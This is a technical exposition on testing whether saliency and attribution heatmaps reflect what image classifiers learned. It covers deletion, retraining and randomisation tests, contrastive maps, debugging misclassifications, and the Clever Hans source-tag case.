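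Whether an experiment can answer "what" as well as "where" also depends partly on how it changes the image. Covering the flicker's red stripe changes its colour, shape and texture all at once, so it cannot show which one mattered. Turning the stripe grey while keeping its shape would test colour alone, and moving it to the wing would test position. Like a grey patch, these edits might produce birds unlike any in the training data, and someone has to think of them first. But they would answer part of the "what" question using only the network's output.

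## Tests of whether the maps reflect the model

Sensitivity maps, LRP and other heatmaps can help answer even a narrow question about a network only if they depend on what it has learned, so both sides of the dispute need a way to check this. Researchers have altered the image, the training data or the network and checked whether the effects fit the map. They can't compare the map with the right answer, because nobody knows which pixels of a photograph a network relied on. Each test assumes something about how a good map should behave, and some of these assumptions are easier to accept than others.

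### Deletion tests

Samek and colleagues reasoned that if a heatmap ranks regions correctly, destroying the highest-ranked ones first should make the class score fall quickly. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours, one at a time in the heatmap's order. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

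If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $f$ is the output for the predicted class, the result of the test is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all images, and $L$ is the number of replacements. AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) is the average drop in the output over the whole process, including the starting point, where the drop is zero. A high value means the output fell early and by a large amount.

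They compared gradient maps, LRP and deconvolution with a random order. Deconvolution is an older backward method that discards negative values. They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three, and deconvolution came second. Gradient maps beat the random order on MIT Places, at least for the first squares, but did worse than the random order on SUN397.

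The same network, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. Samek and colleagues therefore suggest that the SUN397 images lay outside the range it had learned to handle, where its slopes mean little. They think LRP and deconvolution suffer less because they capture broader features. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by repeating the comparison with a network trained on SUN397. Several of them had also developed LRP, although the test does not use LRP's rule that the total stays constant.

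A more basic problem is that a gradient map does not predict what happens when random colours replace a whole square. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that it measures something slightly different. The four-pixel image from earlier shows how much this can matter. The table gives the result of covering two of its pixels with black, in three different orders.

| Order | Drop after one pixel | Drop after two pixels | AOPC |
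|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map (pixel 4, then 3) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.07 |
| Occlusion map, black, 2 pixels wide (pixel 1, then 2) | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.60 |
| Random order, on average | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

In a deletion test, the gradient map does worse than random even though every value in it is correct. A poor result therefore shows that a map is unreliable for predicting the effect of large changes, not that it fails to reflect the model.

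The test also has a problem that affects every method. A photograph covered in squares of coloured noise looks unlike anything in the training data. When the class score falls, the network may have lost information it needs, or it may be reacting to the noise.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in this way classified 63.53% of such images correctly. Most of the useful information was still in the images, and the first network had never learned to use it in that form.

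Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. In every training and test image, they replaced the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that the heatmap ranked highest with the average colour. They then trained a new network from random weights on the altered images. The more its accuracy falls, the better the heatmap is judged to be. They trained five networks for each setting and used two controls that don't depend on any network, a random ranking and an edge detector.

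On ImageNet and on sets of bird and food photographs, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking at any level of removal. SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient.

These poor results apply to signed gradient maps. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed derivative, so a pixel with a derivative of −5 came after a pixel with a derivative of 0. A negative derivative only means that a darker pixel would raise the score, which is little reason to remove that pixel last. When they squared the derivatives, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, gradient maps did slightly better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One averages the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients across the copies.

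Because of the retraining, the test no longer examines the network that produced the maps. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR measures a series of new networks, and so indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. A feature that is important to one network may be dispensable to the next. Hooker and colleagues themselves mention a related limit, which is that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

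They demonstrated the difference on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the other twelve first, as the worst possible heatmap would. Accuracy fell fairly quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until the twelve were gone and they began removing the informative inputs. They conclude that a completely wrong ranking gets credit in the test without retraining.

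However, all 16 inputs in this example also contain a shared disturbance. A linear model can use the twelve uninformative inputs to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The original model probably relied on those twelve inputs, in which case the drop without retraining was partly real. The retrained models show only that a model can manage without them.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. The method proposed in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) at first did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer, but the results became similar after the researchers smoothed their maps. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and a related test, and calls for more cautious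 benchmarking.

One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. A speckled map removes scattered pixels but leaves their neighbours, from which the new network can recover the missing information. A blurred version of the same map removes whole patches. This might partly explain the success of the two SmoothGrad variants, which tended to remove entire objects.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

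A randomisation test alters the network rather than the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working down, and recomputed the maps after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its map for a photograph of a bird should look different from the trained network's. In a second version, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

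Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (Budding, Eitel and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that guided backpropagation mostly reproduced the background of an image instead of the small artificial lesions in it.

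This failure is serious because a heatmap that persists after the network loses everything it learned cannot show what the network learned. It also weakens the Alzheimer's study by Böhle and colleagues, which compared LRP against guided backpropagation.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map's values. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps order the pixels the same way and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the signs were kept, but maps of absolute values still resembled the originals. In those maps, the shape of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

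The multiplication by the input explains this. Take three pixels with values 1, 0 and 1, and suppose that randomising the weights changes their derivatives from (2, 5, −3) to (−1, 4, 2). Gradient times input changes from (2, 0, −3) to (−1, 0, 2), which reverses the order of the pixels. The absolute values change from (2, 0, 3) to (1, 0, 2), and the order stays the same. In absolute values, a pixel with a value of zero comes last whatever the weights are, so the map partly shows the image itself. Removing the signs therefore also hides that the map no longer has anything to do with the trained network.

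Plain gradient maps can also show an object's outline when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer of random weights, in which each ReLU unit covers 3 by 3 pixels and the output is the sum of all the units. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are on. In a uniform area the same pattern repeats, so the derivative is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the map traces edges, and a recognisable bird in a heatmap is not by itself evidence that the network recognised the bird.

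Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, criticize the test for having no threshold for when two maps count as similar and no rule for combining results from many images. They propose that a map has changed if its structural similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical, falls below 0.99, a number taken from research on how people judge image quality. This threshold makes the test more consistent but also very easy to pass, since a map with a similarity of 0.98 has hardly changed. They also average over layers to rate a method on a whole dataset. With ten layers, a method could reach the required average even if its maps changed moderately when one layer was randomized and not at all for the other nine.

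Passing also means much less than failing. A method that scattered dots over the image at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass easily. More generally, two noisy maps tend to have low similarity, so the test favors noisy methods, including plain gradient maps. Adebayo and colleagues would probably accept this, since they present the tests as a way to rule methods out.

Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, requires the map to react to the same things as the prediction, not just to change. For each of 1,000 images, Tan hid 5,000 random combinations of regions and recorded how much the predicted probability and the map changed. The result is the rank correlation between the regions' effects on the prediction and their effects on the map. A similar procedure switches off groups of weights instead of hiding regions.

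On handwritten digits, nearly all methods had an average correlation above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, LRP's average correlation fell from 0.609 to −0.012. Grad-CAM's was only 0.052, while DeepLIFT's was relatively high at 0.351. Plain gradient maps did much worse on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. Guided backpropagation was among the better methods on traffic signs, although it had failed the randomisation test.

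Tan acknowledges that hiding regions produces unnatural images. The test's requirement is also doubtful for gradient maps. For the linear score $4a - 2b + 5c$, the gradient is (4, −2, 5) for every input. Hiding $a$ changes the score but not the map, so the map does worse on the test even though it describes the model perfectly.

### Shifted inputs and repeated training

A developer can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that differ only in this way and produce the same output for every digit. The two networks have identical plain gradient maps, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give different maps for each.

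Suppose the first network computes $S = 2x$ for a single pixel, and the second stores the pixel as $x' = x - 1$ and computes $S = 2(x' + 1)$. For a white pixel, $x = 1$ and $x' = 0$. The derivative is 2 in both networks, but gradient times input is 2 in the first and 0 in the second. They differ because zero represents black in the first network and white in the second. When integrated gradients used a black image as the baseline for both networks, the maps agreed. The experiment is therefore evidence of a careless choice of baseline more than of a flaw in the idea of a contribution.

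Training the same network twice is a more realistic change. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a network, each from different random weights, on ten ImageNet classes. The copies' accuracy ranged only from 87.4% to 89.1%, but their gradient maps for the same photograph often differed. For one picture of a golf ball, the area marked on a single network's map barely overlapped with the average map.

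They calculated the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's value across the copies and combined them into a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

A ratio below 1 means the differences between copies are larger than what the copies share. The table shows the averages for three kinds of network trained on the ten classes. SHAP approximates Shapley values, and the SmoothGrad row averages integrated gradients instead of plain gradients.

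| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

The comparison with Grad-CAM needs some care because the gradients in this calculation have signs, while Grad-CAM by definition has no negative values. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in one network and −1 in another, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 2 and the ratio is 0.5. For the absolute values, 3 and 1, the ratio is 2. Even pure random noise has a ratio of about 1.3 once its signs are removed, so part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from having no negative values. The gradient maps do still share something across networks, since pure noise with signs would have a ratio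 of only about 0.18 for 30 networks.

In one comparison, starting all the copies from the same weights improved the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training images also affects the ratio. In smaller networks, extra layers lowered the ratio and extra width raised it.

Unstable maps can still be correct, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different features, and their maps should then differ. Woerl and colleagues accept this. Their warning is for scientists who use a network's maps to learn about the world, such as which features of a tissue sample predict a disease. For that purpose, they recommend averaging the maps of many networks. Averaging 30 raises the ratio about 5.5-fold. But the average can't show why one particular network made a decision, because it also describes the other 29.

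### Changing the scores without changing the probabilities

The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derive from this a serious problem for maps of a class score. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to the score of every class:

$$\tilde{S}_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } c$$

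The factor $\exp g(x)$ then cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each class score becomes $\nabla S_c(x) + \nabla g(x)$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, the map for a given input can change in any way.

Suppose a classifier computes the scores $2a$ for "cat" and $b$ for "dog", and ignores a third input $c$. The gradient of the "cat" score is (2, 0, 0). Adding $10c$ to both scores changes the gradient to (2, 0, 10), which makes $c$ the brightest part of the map even though changing $c$ cannot affect the probabilities. An occlusion map of the class score has the same problem, because covering $c$ lowers both scores equally.

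*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a real image classifier. In the altered network, Grad-CAM maps of the class score highlighted the upper left corner regardless of where the soccer ball was. The alteration did not change the maps of the probability.

The altered maps still describe the class scores correctly, but most users want to know about the classification, which depends only on the differences between scores. Training doesn't determine $g$ either, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. A map of the probability avoids this problem but fades when the network is confident. A map of the difference between two class scores has neither drawback. The difference equals $\log(P_c/P_k)$, so $g$ cancels, and the map explains why the network scored class $c$ above class $k$.

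The same argument applies to deletion tests that measure the drop in a class score. Srinivas and Fleuret cite Samek and colleagues' test as an example and recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

Srinivas and Fleuret show that the gradients could be anything, but not that ordinary training makes them arbitrary. In practice, the gradients often mark the object. They explain this by proposing that the class scores also work as a rough model of what images of each class look like. The scores' gradients then point towards more typical images of the class, which is not the same as showing how the network tells classes apart.

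To test this, they trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Two versions had extra training terms that improved this implicit model of images, one had a term that made it worse, and the fourth was the standard network. They then removed the pixels with the lowest values in each gradient map and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. It fell least with maps from the two improved versions and most with maps from the worsened version. The improved versions' maps also identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradient maps did. This supports the explanation, but those maps may also have done better because they were less noisy.

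Gradient maps that avoid class scores can still be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret also describe adding a very small, very rapid wave to the training loss, which is calculated from the probability. A wave of $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it can change the derivative by up to 10. An occlusion map would change by at most 0.002, and averaging over noisy images, as SmoothGrad does, would remove most of the wave. Other attacks alter the image instead of the network, and Woerl and colleagues cite work in which minimal changes were enough to produce arbitrary maps.

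These manipulations matter most when a network's supplier has something to hide. An auditor who receives only gradient maps of the class scores can't rule out that the supplier has manipulated them without changing any classification.

### Impossibility theorems

Methods that measure contributions also have theoretical limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that the contributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate contributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP are the main examples. The paper proves that, for any reasonably flexible family of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing on questions about how a model would respond to changes near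 a given input, such as which features it wrongly relies on or what a person could change to get a different decision.

A complete method can assign an input the same contribution in two models that respond differently to small changes in it. Let each model have a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. One model computes $S = x$. The other rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls along the line $S = 3 - 2x$. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method has to assign the input a contribution of 1 in both cases. But a slightly larger input raises the first model's score and lowers the second's, as the derivatives at the input, 1 and −2, show.

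The theorems do not cover plain gradient maps, which are not complete, but gradients can still mislead about larger steps, as the saturated examples showed. The results also concern the worst case, so they don't indicate how often integrated gradients mislead people about networks in actual use. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to start with a concrete question and run the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. Occlusion does this for one question, which is how the output changes when a particular patch covers a particular region.

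## What a map shows about a single misclassification

A sensitivity map can help explain why a network misclassified a photograph. It can show that the output depended on something other than the object being classified, such as the background or a second object.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's maps shows how a network can label an image by a second object when the main one is partly hidden. The photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the grey square, the most probable label was "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the label changed to "tennis ball".

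The network had classified the original photograph correctly, so the square caused this error. The map of the probability of "pomeranian" shows that this class becomes less probable when the square covers the face, but only the map of labels shows which class replaces it.

To investigate a real error, one can cover parts of the image and look for a change from the wrong label to the right one. If a network labels a photograph of a dog "tennis ball", and covering the ball changes the label to "pomeranian", the error probably depended on the ball. But a map that shows only labels doesn't show effects too small to change the label. For example, a patch might lower the wrong class's probability from 0.90 to 0.50 and raise the right class's from 0.05 to 0.45. The label would stay the same, although the wrong class's lead would have fallen from 0.85 to 0.05.

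### Why a map of the winning class can mislead

Someone examining an error might start with a map of the class that the network chose. That map shows what affects the wrong class's score. The error, however, depends on the gap between that score and the right class's score, and some regions affect both scores equally. Take an image with two regions and the following derivatives:

| Region | Wrong class's score | Right class's score | Gap between them |
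|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The wrong class's map ranks region 1 first, but brightening region 1 by 0.1 raises both scores by 0.2 and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Brightening region 2 by 0.1 raises the wrong score by 0.1 and lowers the right one by 0.1, so the gap grows by 0.2. If the maps are unipolar, adding the right class's map would not help, because both maps would be (2, 1), just as Rudin's heatmaps for the husky and the flute look alike.

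The solution is again to map the difference between the two scores. If $S_w$ is the wrong class's score and $S_r$ the right class's, the network prefers the wrong class as long as $D = S_w - S_r$ is positive. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$D(x + \delta) \approx D(x) + \left(\nabla S_w - \nabla S_r\right)^{T} \delta$$

The difference between the two gradients is a contrastive map. In the example it is (0, 2). If the wrong class leads by 0.1, darkening region 2 by slightly more than 0.05 puts the right class ahead, but no small change to region 1 does. The equivalent for an occlusion map is the drop in the wrong class's score minus the drop in the right class's score.

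*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to answer the question "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and the person asking supplies Q. For an error, Q is the correct class, so making the map requires knowing the right answer. The map also ignores all other classes, so a change that removes the wrong class's lead over the correct one might let a third class win.

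Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, include all the classes by weighting them. Their map for class $t$ is the expression in brackets below:

$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1 - P_t)\left(\nabla S_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla S_s\right), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1 - P_t}$$

The method subtracts a probability-weighted average of the other classes' gradients from the gradient of the class score. The resulting map has the same pattern as an ordinary gradient map of the probability. It only leaves out the factor $P_t(1-P_t)$, which would make the map fade when the network is confident.

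This weighting works less well for misclassifications. If the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.80 and the right class 0.04, the right class gets only a fifth of the weight, so the map mostly contrasts the predicted class with other wrong classes.

### Tests of contrastive maps

Wang and Wang illustrate their contrastive method with a photograph of a seabird. The network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. They made an ordinary and a contrastive heatmap for "albatross" using Grad-CAM without its last step, which removes negative values. They then blurred the regions with negative values, which are supposed to count against "albatross". The probability of "albatross" fell below 0.05 when they used the ordinary heatmap and rose to 0.835 when they used the contrastive one.

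*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) reports that the figure in the original paper wrongly labels the bird an albatross. That label makes this look like a corrected error.

Eriksson and colleagues also repeated the main experiments. In one of these, Wang and Wang tested nine networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value very slightly in the direction that a map indicated. Following the gradient of the class score raised the score, but the probability and the accuracy did not rise to match. Following the weighted contrastive map raised the probability and the accuracy most. Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern after correcting an error in the published formula and learning from Wang and Wang that the changes had been three times as large as reported.

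The other experiment used photographs of birds from 200 species, limited to photographs in which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. The researchers kept only the regions that a heatmap marked as evidence for the second species, or only those marked as evidence against it, and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the second species had an average probability of 0.29 when only the top two species were considered. The table gives its probability after blurring, with the results of the reproduction in brackets.

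| Regions left unblurred | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Contrastive Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the second species | 0.41 (0.46) | 0.78 (0.76) |
| Evidence against the second species | 0.42 (0.40) | 0.14 (0.20) |

With ordinary Grad-CAM, the second species became more probable whichever regions remained, so the signs in those heatmaps were of little use in explaining the choice between the two species. The signs in the contrastive heatmaps were correct on average.

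Eriksson and colleagues consider both results unsurprising, because the contrastive map is computed from the probability and the tests measure the probability. This is certainly true of the tiny changes but less obvious for blurring, which alters the image far more than the small changes a gradient describes. Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps, however. Theirs had much larger negative areas, and the original paper doesn't explain how its heatmaps were drawn.

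Neither study tests misclassified images separately, but the benefit may be smaller when the network is confidently wrong. In photographs where the second species had a probability below 0.1, the top species had an average probability of 0.985. Keeping the regions that counted in its favor gave almost the same result with both kinds of heatmap, 0.981 and 0.979. Eriksson and colleagues found that gradients tend to be larger for classes with higher scores. In a confident error, subtracting the right class's small gradient may therefore change the wrong class's map very little. They suggest scaling the maps to the same magnitude before subtracting, but the result would no longer measure how the gap between the two classes' scores changes.

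Contrastive maps also work well on language models, which choose among thousands of possible next words. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) asked why GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary maps usually score the word just before the prediction highest, here "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlighted "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlighted "stop".

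One test of contrastive maps used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 such patterns and two models, contrastive maps generally ranked these deciding words higher than ordinary maps did, and the advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. Ordinary maps did not always beat random values. The deciding word is close to a right answer for what a map should highlight, although a model could choose the grammatical word because of some other cue in the sentence.

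A contrastive map can also be made by altering the image instead of taking gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* that people felt more confident when they saw such maps than standard ones, though feeling more confident does not necessarily mean they understood the error correctly.

### Which causes of an error a map can distinguish

Even a map that correctly identifies the regions responsible for the gap doesn't show why the network made the mistake. The image may contain misleading evidence, like the ball, or lack evidence that the network needs. The network may have learned from wrongly labelled images. The image may be unlike the training images, or a feature inside the network may respond to the wrong thing. Several of these problems can occur together, and they require different fixes.

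Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, created some of these faults on purpose and tested 15 kinds of heatmap on them, including plain maps of the gradient's absolute values. To produce misleading evidence, they pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images told empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

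Most of the heatmaps reflected this. Gradient maps had a structural similarity of 0.62 to an ideal map that marked only the background, while random maps scored almost zero. The gradient maps scored 0.83 against a second reference map, but that reference was made partly from the method's own map of the background without the animal, so the high score is less impressive. The test shows that maps can reveal dependence on a background when the background is the dominant cue, but an ordinary error may depend on it much less.

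The pixels that mislead a network can also be on the object itself. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Shu and colleagues, 2022) shows a leopard that a network misclassified as a jaguar, with the highlighted pixels on the animal. In such a case, a map can rule out the background as the main cause, but it can't show whether the shape of the spots or their colour misled the network.

Missing evidence is harder to detect. Levin and colleagues also show beagles mistaken for basset hounds, and the reverse. Leg length is a major difference between the breeds, but these photographs were taken from above or leave out the legs. No map can highlight legs that are not in the picture. Occlusion can only remove more evidence, and a gradient map describes changes too small to add a leg or uncover the rooster's feathers. Photographing the same dog from the side would be a better test.

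The Pomeranian example shows how missing evidence can be mistaken for misleading evidence. Suppose someone received only the photograph with the grey square over the dog's face and made an occlusion map for "tennis ball". The map would probably highlight the ball, and the viewer could conclude that the ball caused the error. That is true, but the covered face also caused it, since uncovering the face would correct the error. The map can suggest only the first cause because the face isn't visible in the photograph.

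To test whether maps reveal wrong training labels, Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of their training images. They then compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of the fault. This is understandable, since a map is computed from an image and a set of weights, neither of which records which training label was wrong.

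The label of a misclassified image can also be wrong. Levin and colleagues show a photograph officially labeled "passenger car" for which the network's answer, "locomotive", is arguably better. A map might highlight the locomotive, but a person has to look at the photograph to see that the label is wrong.

To test maps on unfamiliar inputs, Adebayo and colleagues gave small pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. They compared the resulting maps with those from a network trained on clothing. The gradient maps looked fairly alike, with similarity scores of 0.57 to 0.70, even though the correlation between their pixel rankings was about zero. Someone looking at one of these maps could easily miss that the network had never been trained on clothing. Comparing the rankings would reveal the difference, but this requires a network trained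 on clothing, and anyone who had one could use its classification instead.

Of the five causes, a map identifies misleading evidence best, especially when that evidence is separate from the object. Finding a faulty internal feature requires examining the weights.

### From the faulty weights back to the image

Levin and colleagues apply the idea of a gradient map to the network's weights. They compute the derivative of the training loss with respect to every weight. This loss is large when the correct class has a low probability. If the derivative for a weight is large, a small change to that weight would greatly reduce the error. The method needs the correct label, as does a contrastive map against the right class.

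The network they examined most has millions of weights, so they combine the weights of each convolutional filter, a group of weights that detects one pattern at different positions. If filter $k$ has $n_k$ weights $\theta_i$, its saliency is

$$s_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in k} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} \right|, \qquad \hat{s}_k = \frac{s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s_k$ over a large set of images. A high standardised value $\hat{s}_k$ identifies a filter that matters more for this image than it usually does. Without standardisation, filters in early layers would dominate the ranking because they have large derivatives for almost every image. If a filter's saliency has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a saliency of 0.07 gives a standardised value of 5.

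Levin and colleagues checked the ranking by switching filters off in ResNet-50, a common image network, for all the ImageNet validation images it misclassified. Switching off the 100 highest-ranked filters reduced the probability of the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. The share of corrected images peaked at 12%, with around 30 filters off. However, switching off the highest-ranked filters also lowered the network's confidence on images it had classified correctly. This weakens the evidence that the filters are at fault, since they may simply be influential.

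In their fine-tuning check, Levin and colleagues updated filters instead of removing them. For each of more than 10,000 misclassified images, they took one training step on that image alone and updated only a limited number of filters. Updating the 150 highest-ranked filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as updating the whole network did. The method nearly guarantees this result because the ranking measures how strongly the loss responds to each filter, and they call it a sanity check.

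A more independent test used images that took no part in the training step. For each misclassified image, the researchers selected the ten misclassified images with the most similar filter rankings from a separately collected test set. Updating the highest-ranked filters corrected more of these neighbours than updating random or low-ranked ones. This suggests that the ranking reflects something similar errors share, not just a way to fit one image. But the comparison leaves out images the network originally classified correctly, and according to the paper's appendix, the updates also introduced new errors.

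To return from the filters to the image, Levin and colleagues select the ten highest-ranked filters and multiply their values by 100 to create an exaggerated profile $s'$. The map is

$$M = \left| \nabla_x\, d\left(\hat{s}(x),\, s'\right) \right|$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance, which measures how much two lists of numbers differ in their proportions. Bright pixels are those where a small change would most affect how far these ten filters stand out from the rest. It is still a unipolar sensitivity map, but of the filters' part in the error instead of a class score.

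Their main example is a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 classified as a killer whale. The map highlighted a seal and a boat. The network might have mistaken the seal for a killer whale, so they covered the seal first, and then the other highlighted areas. The last column of the table gives the gap between the two class scores, calculated as the log of the probability ratio.

| Covered area | Killer whale | Great white shark | Score gap |
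|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 4.1% | 2.96 |
| Seal | 53.5% | 11.8% | 1.51 |
| Seal and boat | 24.2% | 43.9% | −0.59 |
| Larger area around both | 12.9% | 58.7% | −1.52 |

Covering the seal halved the gap but did not correct the error. Covering the boat as well reduced the gap by another 2.1 points and made "great white shark" the most probable class. Covering a person or an area of water that the map had not highlighted made the wrong class more probable. Levin and colleagues suggest that the network associates sea creatures near man-made structures with killer whales, which often appear with similar structures in ImageNet.

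They also pasted the seal and the boat onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, but by only 3.75% on average. The two objects' large effect in the original photograph must therefore also depend on the rest of the scene.

A broader test by Levin and colleagues supports the map. They took misclassified images with a box around the labelled object and covered the pixels outside the box that the map highlighted most. On average, this made the right class more probable and the wrong class less probable. Covering the same number of random pixels outside the box made no significant difference. The map also passed a randomisation test.

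*Where do Models go Wrong?* argues that a map of the predicted class can miss the features behind an error. In the shark photograph, Grad-CAM for "killer whale" highlighted the boat and the sky much less than the paper's method did. But the paper's method used the correct label, and Grad-CAM didn't. A fairer comparison would have been with a contrastive map of "killer whale" against "great white shark", which also uses the correct label and needs no ranking of filters. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the method's success comes from finding the responsible weights and how much from using the correct label.

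## Whether maps uncover systematic faults in a model

A network can also give correct answers by relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark that appears mostly on photographs of one class. If the test photographs come from the same collection, the shortcut works on them too, and the network's accuracy stays high. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. A shortcut may cause no errors until someone uses the network on data from another source, so a method that exposed it beforehand would be very useful.

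### A classifier that recognised horses by a tag

The best-known success is reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that computes a statistical summary of small image patches and feeds it to a linear model. Their average precision on horses was similar, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

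The network's LRP heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's marked the lower left corner, where the photograph had a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

Two edits confirmed the suspicion. When the researchers removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier detected a horse. The edits are also better evidence than the heatmaps that the network did not use the tag. The network's heatmaps came from LRP with α = 2, and Sixt and colleagues found that heatmaps made with this setting barely respond to a network's last layers, so a heatmap centred on the horse proves little by itself.

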